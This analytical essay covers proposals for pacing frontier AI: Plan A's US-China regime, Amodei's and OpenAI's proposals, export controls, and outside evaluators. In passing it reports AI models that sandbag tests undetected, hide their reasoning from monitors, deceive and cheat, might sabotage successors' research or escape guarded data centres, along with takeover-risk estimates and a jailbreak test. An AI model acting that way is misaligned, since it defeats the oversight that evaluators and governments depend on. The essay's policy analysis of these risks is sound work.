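In Plan A, several shocks like the one caused by Anthropic's Mythos model have convinced Washington by the late 2020s that it is losing control of events. Its analysts still warn that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so the president proposes a joint regime and Beijing accepts. AI 2040 considers Beijing's acceptance plausible because Chinese leaders would have similar fears about AI. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

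Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead. Both countries would give up secret AI research and let each other's auditors into their data centres. The blogger hardlyworking1 gives the order of events in *Executive summary*.

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models, while existing models keep running.
3. Governments negotiate for a long period.
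4. Training resumes under joint rules.

Meanwhile, the two governments take control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones through sales records. They move the chips into licensed data centres, called *whitesites*, where each side can monitor the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

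The central rule is *total research transparency*. Companies publish their research and algorithms but not their model weights. Each government can then see what the other's researchers are doing, and outside scientists can challenge a company's claim that its next model is safe. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way the regime would decide on its regulations.

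Under Plan A, China and the United States set a ceiling on how capable a model may be from the early 2030s, and raise it at the same time and rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train the models and offer them worldwide. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but have little say. The plan aims for most of the improvement to come from larger training runs, because governments can control chips more easily than ideas.

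In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Millions or billions of AI systems at that level work on alignment and most other problems. They also take most office jobs, and the US government pays every citizen a dividend that grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Around 2040 in the story, once everyone is very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power. Humans continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says the timing is only for the sake of the narrative, and that he would wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised it.

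### Why the slowdown has a deadline

Plan A is meant to move as quickly as is safe, because the deal is not expected to last. Astral Codex Ten points to the last nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States. Russia stopped participating in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Ordinary hardware also keeps improving. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says governments might have to tax or redesign consumer chips once production reached about twice its current level, which on present trends would happen in the mid-2030s.

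The other deadline comes from the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government using them in secret would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reader found this baffling, since the slowdown begins only about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, and the cheating government could use everyone else's published algorithms.

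A rough calculation shows what the estimate depends on. Suppose a project would take all of a country's chips one year at today's efficiency. If a secret programme has a fraction $h$ of the chips, and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the programme needs $T$ years, where

$$h \times \frac{g^{T}-1}{\ln g} = 1$$

With 1.5% of the chips, the programme would take 67 years if algorithms never improved and about 14 years if they improved by 20% a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, as it has recently, the programme would take just under four years. The chips would probably start to fail after about five years, which would hurt a slow programme more than a fast one. So a decade of safety is believable only if the regime greatly slows algorithmic progress.

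People disagree about whether publishing all research would do that. AI Futures Project argues that companies will invest less in finding better algorithms if they can't keep them secret. But a government with hidden chips would still benefit from everything the others published. A critic in the same discussion wants to restrict publication instead, as MIRI's draft treaty would, and points out that Google published the transformer for anyone to use. AI Futures Project replied that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but said it was open to restrictions if the political will existed. Another reader said that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could secretly use it.

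Publication is also irreversible. A commenter on *AI 2040* worried that new techniques could make already downloaded models dangerous. Plan A can slow the training of new models in whitesites, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Starting at home

In *AI 2040*, an international agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. A month later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the reverse order might be better. The United States would restrict its own companies first, then try to extend the limits to China and other countries.

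The group drew up four options in about a week and presents them as tentative. It would start with the simplest, then move to either the second or the third, and eventually to the fourth.

| Option | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers | They could prepare training data for later use |
| Compute shares | At least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to published safety research | Most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak |
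| Older models only | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to recognise AI research when they see it |
| Risk limit | Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a maximum | The estimates may be wrong or politically biased |

All the group's members would start pacing aggressively at about the point when companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all want the government to try a moderate version immediately, preferably by requiring companies to devote 5–20% of their compute to safety.

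If American companies stopped, China would probably need months to catch up, though the usual objection to stopping is that China would win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that catching up would take China about a year because it would have fewer new models to copy. MIRI's team estimated six months. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a race might give China better models to steal. If China did not follow the American example and came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

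Domestic limits are easier to start because they don't require negotiating with China, but the group thinks they could gain at most a year or so. An international agreement might gain decades. Starting at home could also weaken the argument for that agreement. In Plan A, China accepts an enforced tie partly because it is losing. After an American pause of nearly a year, China would no longer be far behind, and the United States would have less to offer. The group's best answer is that companies could use the pause to improve their security, which might leave the United States with a larger lead later, but this depends on them doing so faster than China catches up.

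### A deal made in an emergency

Another scenario, from September 2026, fits the domestic and international steps into a few weeks. It begins when a US president, alarmed about superintelligence, summons the heads of the AI companies to the White House. The process would look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which about fifteen people made the main decisions in thirteen days, than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and another two to take effect.

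1. For two to four weeks, officials scramble to agree on a first deal. The president asks American companies to sign a charter that says what they will not do and how they will check each other, and offers China incentives and threats to join.
2. An interim deal buys about three months. It places strict limits on the few data centres that could train a model capable of recursive self-improvement.
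3. Governments use that time to negotiate a lasting agreement, probably with Congress and other countries involved.
4. They build superintelligence later, if people want it and researchers know how to do it safely.

The interim emergency deal relies on spies, satellites and inspectors because a frightened government will not trust equipment it has never used. Plan A also starts with a crude temporary agreement, but that agreement pauses all training, while the emergency deal would only require companies to stop before recursive self-improvement. If Amodei is right that an early form of this has already begun, the president would have to choose a stopping point within a gradual process.

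Three months also seems too short, because Plan A's monitoring equipment would take at least a year, though government spending on the scale of the US response to Covid could speed this up. Fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying AI agreements today. AI Futures Project warns that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Leaders would then have to choose between an expensive interim deal and one that was easy to cheat on.

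### Whether leaders would act before a disaster

Plan A depends on leaders becoming alarmed before a catastrophe. A reader who admired AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought it took this for granted. By about 2028, politicians would have to believe that superintelligence was coming and that AI policy was inseparable from China policy. The reader said that most politicians treat the two as unrelated, and that an alarmed government might take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out.

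Events in 2026 support some of this scepticism. The July attack was the kind of shock that starts the process in Plan A, but President Trump showed no sign of alarm in his speech to the UN two months later. Plan A assumes several such shocks, and later ones may be more persuasive. Alexander defends the plan by arguing that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plan is available, so someone should have a good one ready. That is a good reason to write the plan, but it does not show that the crisis will come early enough.

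Chinese leaders would have to be convinced too. A critic in the discussion with AI Futures Project objected that the scenario equates China's interests with those of Xi Jinping and his inner circle, even though a deal that enriched ordinary citizens could weaken the leaders' power. Another participant replied that losing a race to superintelligence would endanger the leaders much more, but conceded that they currently see AI as just an important economic and military technology. If so, they have little reason yet to accept the deal.

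### Setting the speed

Governments can raise a ceiling on AI's abilities in small steps only if they can measure those abilities. The AI Futures Project suggests supplementing something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, with private tests. A general index could miss the abilities that matter most, so the group would focus it on risky ones, such as automating AI research.

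A company might train its model to do badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and having other AI systems review the company's work. OpenAI's finding that Astra can underperform without being detected makes the problem more urgent, but it does not show that these countermeasures would fail.

Auditors can measure shares of compute more easily, but a fixed share slows AI most when it is least dangerous. The nine-month rule does the opposite, because a nine-month-old model is much further behind when progress is fast. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research on its successor.

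A limit on risk addresses the danger most directly, but nobody knows how to set one precisely. In AI 2040's example, an unrestrained takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers that chance to about 40%, which AI 2040 translates into roughly 1% a month with three frontier companies. But if each company independently ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% after only 17 months. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month. AI 2040 stresses that the figures are only an example, but they show how hard it would be to turn a tolerable total risk into a monthly rule.

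Regulators would also have to react quickly. One critic of Plan A imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. American regulators, who have 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, take months to realise that the method matters, and by then everybody has copied it. The critic doubted that rules on algorithms could do more than halve the speed of progress. He or she would rather destroy chip factories and lithography machines, which might take 10 to 20 years to replace.

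AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that 100,000 hidden chips would give a cheater a much greater advantage in a world with few other chips. The critic thought spies would probably find a secret project using hidden chips, and that both governments would be too frightened of AI to attempt one.

### When one side expects to win

Plan A calls for the leading country to stop when it may be closest to winning. In the illustrative game, a 10% risk of catastrophe made racing alone unattractive, but a government could believe that going slightly above the agreed limit carried a much smaller risk. A commenter on the plan argued that each side would always gain some advantage from a model slightly better than the limit, however low it was. Another replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them.

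*AI 2040* proposes enforcing the deal through *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country can destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses. Data centres keep growing during the slowdown, so a country that broke the agreement could use the spare capacity to speed up AI development suddenly. Hendrycks complained in the discussion of *AI 2040* that the scenario did not mention MAIM, which he considers the more general idea. The threat to destroy chips is more practical under the treaty than in a standoff without one, because each side already knows where almost all of the other's chips are. But it would no longer deter a country that used AI to build defences the other could not penetrate.

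A country could also pull ahead without breaking the limits on AI. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year respectively, America's would be about nine times larger after ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that both countries monitor. The agreement would then cover much of the economy as well as AI, which would give the governments many more reasons to quarrel.

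### What the extra time would buy

The main purpose of the slowdown is to let AI systems solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. Because these systems might be misaligned, Plan A keeps them in guarded data centres. The network connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them for suspicious behaviour.

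Scher and colleagues objected to using AI for alignment research during a short pause, because systems strong enough to help might be too dangerous to trust. One reader of Plan A similarly doubted that humans would still be in charge after years alongside millions of human-level AI systems. A defender replied that if control failed at that level, governments could stop at a lower level of capability, and if alignment took longer, they could extend the pause. Weaker systems would contribute less to the research, though, and a longer pause would give hidden projects more time.

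The guards would also need to read the models' written reasoning, which Alexander expects companies to keep readable once they no longer have to race. Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor, so companies might have to abandon methods they came to rely on before the deal.

Solving alignment in the narrow sense might not be enough either. People would still have to decide which values to give the AI systems, and would want those systems to give good advice on questions such as what counts as suffering. Replying to a critic, one of the scenario's authors conceded that making AI good at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

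One participant wanted a much longer halt, so that people could first use genetics to become more intelligent. A defender of Plan A answered that raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 40 years.

The extra time could also be unnecessary. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted the scenario to pay more attention to a future in which recursive self-improvement stalls. In that case, a rising ceiling would do less harm than a prohibition because useful progress could continue. But the two governments would have moved the world's AI chips and published their companies' research to prevent a danger that was not imminent.

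## Slowing down behind a lead: Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals

Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead over China in return for a slowdown that both countries could enforce. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to keep and extend their lead, and to use part of it for safety. A company a year ahead could hold back a worrying model for three months and still be ahead, without needing Beijing's agreement.

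*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's September essay as arguing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies are ahead. Amodei fears that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will take the lead and neglect alignment. He thinks that even if those projects kept control of their AI, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily.

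### Two pictures of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two ways the competition could turn out. In the version Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company made a jump as large as Mythos in 2028, China would have nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030.

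In the other version, the controls leak or Washington loosens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains more ground by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and by selling cheap models and data centres abroad.

Anthropic also expects a close race to make companies careless, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and governments reluctant to regulate. It has little confidence in Chinese developers' precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

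Neither picture includes an AI system that escapes its developer's control, although the lead is supposed to give developers time to prevent that. Bauschard makes a similar criticism of Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes it will keep obeying governments. A long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, and Anthropic's May paper doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

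Estimates of America's current lead over China are rough. In May, Anthropic put it at "at least several months". In November, Amodei said that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, and MIRI's team about six. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if it is measured by how soon China could push the frontier forward itself. He has a point, because a laboratory that is behind can copy the leader's work but would have to advance the frontier without that help. Most of these estimates are well below the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred future.

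### Export controls

Anthropic expects chips to make up the difference. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

Some critics expect a shortage of chips to push Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that researchers find such methods by running experiments, which also need chips, so an advantage in compute should lead to an advantage in algorithms. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named the lack of chips as one of their main constraints. Their statements are better evidence than Anthropic's opinion, since Anthropic competes with them.

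Yet Chinese models were only months behind after more than three years of controls. Anthropic blames this on three gaps:

- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Data centres abroad.** The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. US law covered the sale of chips but not their use from a distance.
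- **Distillation.** Chinese companies train their models on answers that they collect from American ones, often through fraudulent accounts.

The US rule of 16 November 2026 addresses the data centres abroad by restricting remote access to chips. It led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such a broad suspension would also affect buyers with no Chinese customers. Two months earlier, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* had pointed out that for a country in third place, such as India, every measure that slows China slows everyone else too.

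Closing the gaps would probably lengthen the lead, but nobody can be confident that the lead would double. Chinese laboratories already own many chips, and a rule on remote access would not stop smuggling or distillation.

### The call for pacing

The word *pacing* became popular after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were asking for the ability to slow down later, a much smaller request than a slowdown now.

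The Institute for Progress broke the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good response. It found real but uncertain evidence for the first. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The Institute thought the other two claims depended more on argument than on measurement.

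It proposes an if-then rule for pacing. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power into serving customers, building applications, or making AI and society safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but the aim would be to keep it from making a jump as large as Mythos every day.

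Most of the Institute's 23 recommendations are preparations. It wants Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, the government to help companies fight distillation, and agencies to write security standards for model weights. A consortium of government and industry would build a data centre where outsiders could verify all the computing. American diplomats would use their talks with China to draft guidelines on rapid advances in AI. The Institute chose measures worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, which makes them easy to support. But someone would still have to make the hardest decision, which is where to set the thresholds.

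### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gradually came to support pacing. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws and chip controls, until then the main requests of safety advocates, were not enough. He called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that an agency could block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

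In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September after the Hugging Face attack, he went further. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and having outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer lets independent assessors work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check the training process as well as finished models, and they report incidents.
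2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Coordination with China.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out this passage.

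The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. An intermediate level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the superpowers agreed to cap their missiles.

Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have dangerous behavior to study. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use a slowdown to work on alignment, testing, more disciplined operations, and research into what happens inside a model.

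He believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which he puts at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A slowdown of a year or two would be possible only if export controls first produced the long lead that *2028* describes, or if China slowed down as well. In the first case, the United States would have to use up most or all of the lead that Anthropic considers essential.

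The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, but President Trump did not. He said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Congress should require. Diario TI sets out the five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers.

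| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives outside assessors access like an employee's |
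| Speed limit on self-improvement | For 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model may not help build later frontier models, except in safety work |
| Pacing | Regulators block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety |

Because the law would cover internal use, it would reach models like the one behind most of the July attack.

The speed limit is the newest part. Amodei accepts that developers will use AI to help with research, but he opposes full recursive self-improvement, without humans, which he thinks may soon be possible. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He compares the wait imposed by the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, and give people time to study a model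 before relying on it. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Amodei would also rely on a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for the capability thresholds. He prefers these thresholds to limits on computing power but has proposed no numbers for them. Unlike the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty, capability thresholds would not weaken whenever someone found a more efficient training method. But an agency would have to measure what a model can do, and Astra has shown that a model can underperform on request without testers noticing.

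He also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could pass stricter laws, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for negligence. Zvi, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects continue and Anthropic is holding back the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

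The company is moving more than 100 people to work on security, alignment and monitoring. It has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will use the model only for safety and alignment research. Amodei concedes that this is far shorter than the wait he wants Congress to impose. He describes all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

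### What a wait would cost

Suppose the American leader stops completely during each wait while China continues at its usual speed. If the lead is $L$ days and the wait for each model lasts $w$ days, each wait shortens the lead by $w$ days, so the lead is gone after $L/w$ models.

| Length of wait | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead | Models until a 6-month lead is gone | Models until a 12-month lead is gone |
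|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 4% | 13 | 26 |
| 60 days | 33% | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| 90 days | 49% | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The United States could wait 90 days once even with a short lead, but doing so for every major model would eventually use up the lead unless it grew again in between. With two such models a year, 90-day waits would take up about 180 days a year. To keep the lead constant, export controls would have to hold China to about half the pace at which the United States advances between waits, or about two thirds of that pace if the waits were 60 days.

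These figures exaggerate the cost, because the company would not be idle. Its staff could keep working with the previous model. If research continued at a fraction $r$ of its normal speed, each wait would cost only

$$w(1-r)$$

days. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because AI helps with the work. If losing access to the newest model halved the speed of research, a 90-day wait would cost 45 days, and a six-month lead would last for about four models. The real loss is probably smaller today, since the previous model is also useful. It would grow as AI took over more of the research, so the wait would become most expensive at the time when it mattered most.

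Slowing American development might also slow China's, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to copy. But the wait restricts only how developers use new models in their own research. Unless the law also delayed sales, an American company could sell a model before it was allowed to use that model to build the next one. A Chinese laboratory that got access through a false account could use the model for research immediately.

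The phrase "much more capable" is also a problem because a developer could train several slightly better models in a row and argue that none of them triggered the wait. Regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, rather than with its predecessor.

### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews reports that OpenAI would let the limits rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman warned that people might struggle to control even a well-intentioned system if it far exceeded their understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to say the same.

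The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models using *perplexity* alongside other tests. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold.

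Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to everything that might come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the $i$-th token that actually appeared, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half has a perplexity of 4. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

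The measure is attractive as a common yardstick because developers can calculate it throughout training and it does not depend on whether a model performs to its full ability on a test. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a shared measure of capability.

Perplexity is a poor guide to several of the dangers that developers most need to control. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model a much more capable hacker or researcher without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and may even make those predictions worse. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity threshold while its agents became far more dangerous. Perplexity also would not measure what hundreds of agents can do together.

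Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a rare but important skill. If a model learns to predict one crucial token in every thousand, raising its probability from 1% to 99%, and changes in no other way, its perplexity falls by less than half a percent.

Scores also depend on the chosen text, how each model divides it into tokens, and whether the model saw it in training. Developers could solve much of this with a secret test set and a standard unit of length. But no prediction score can show what a model is inclined to do, or whether people can follow its reasoning. Two models might predict text equally well even if one wrote out its reasoning and the other, like a more extreme version of Astra, kept most of it hidden. OpenAI would therefore have to rely mostly on its other tests.

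### The White House Accord

OpenAI's proposal gives government no specific role, and the only national arrangement so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (*'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

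The accord shows that the administration will accept outside scrutiny of AI companies, at least in principle. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But the accord does not slow anyone down, and a company that ignored it would face only embarrassment.

### Who would benefit

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. Karpf adds that Amodei's worry about AI was not enough to make him delay selling shares to the public. The sale on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record.

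The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply with the rules. The New Indian Express draws on the economist George Stigler's theory of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it to keep competitors out. The newspaper says the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) persuaded Trump in August to kill a proposed self-regulatory body because they thought it would entrench the top three laboratories.

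Amodei answers that the law would exempt smaller companies. The exemption would protect a start-up only until it reached the frontier, when it would face the same costs as Anthropic with less money to pay them. The New Indian Express also notes that companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them, and that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March.

Anthropic's lobbying is more damaging to its case. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, says the company has backed only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the draft would also have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says he wants nearly the opposite, and promises to make it one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock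 suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which would be a fair test and better than guessing at his motives.

### Agreements among competitors

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to delay their products. Such an agreement would make customers wait for better AI, while the companies could keep charging for what they already sold. Amodei therefore wants a waiver so that developers can agree to limit the pace of progress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but accepts that companies could hold properly structured safety talks.

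*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four ways developers might pause when tests reveal a dangerous ability: under public pressure, by agreement among themselves, when a shared auditor triggers it, or because the law requires it. A legal duty largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the state rather than making a deal with its competitors. Amodei's November principles mostly take this approach. OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, so it is more exposed to antitrust objections.

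Until Congress acts, a company that waits alone may lose customers to a competitor. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Embedded evaluators are meant to make promises verifiable, and in some ways they could. For example, an evaluator with access to a company's records could check whether staff had used a new model for capabilities research during a 14-day wait.

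But evaluators depend on the companies that invite them. The New Indian Express contrasts them with bank examiners, who work for the supervisor, not the bank, and notes that Anthropic keeps a "narrow" power to redact the evaluators' findings. Karpf (2026) adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to examiners because the government can impose serious penalties. The investor David Sacks says the evaluator METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

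Early experience with outside evaluators is mixed. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data to estimate how fast the company was progressing, and Anthropic let it publish the unflattering result. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Zvi says that both Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators less than full employee access to protect trade secrets.

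A law could fix the lack of penalties by giving evaluators public funding and letting regulators act on their reports. It would still have to define what counts as safe enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one by one could become "safety-washing", which endorses companies that continue to act dangerously. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, thinks waits of 60 to 90 days would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Representative Casar answered Amodei by repeating his call for a ban.

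Checking China's compliance would be harder, since its laboratories have no reason to admit American evaluators. The New Indian Express objects to the comparison with SALT because satellites could count missile silos but cannot measure how fast an AI is improving its successor. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A speed limit with China would need inspectors, as well as network taps and other tools that engineers are still developing.

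### Whether a lead brings China to the table

Anthropic argues that the United States can best influence China on safety when it has a large lead. The lead would give Washington something to bargain with and let American companies take precautions without fear of losing. This argument has some support in *AI 2040*, where China accepts a slowdown partly because it is behind.

Bauschard thinks a large lead could have the opposite effect. Beijing might see it as a reason to act before the advantage became permanent, and Triolo has the same worry about Taiwan. Alberto reports that China's Global Times responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing him of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

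The New Indian Express applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players compete, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In the case called *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan assumes this case and would withhold chips to prevent the sprint. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, rather than when it has fewer chips.

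This is a reason to tell China more about dangerous incidents, perhaps through the channel the two governments announced in September. It is a weaker argument against the controls, because a laggard with too few chips may want to sprint but be unable to. The model cannot show how severe the shortage would have to be to prevent a sprint.

Whether governments pause also depends on how much they think is at stake. In its May paper, Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line after which one side has won for good. If both governments agreed, neither would expect to lose everything by waiting. But Trump says that the winner wins outright, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Such statements make the stakes look higher and a Chinese pause less likely.

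Export controls could still support an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for restraint it could verify. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while negotiating with China on safety. On those terms, China would have to slow down and accept staying behind, and Washington would have little to offer in exchange.

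## What the United States and China have agreed

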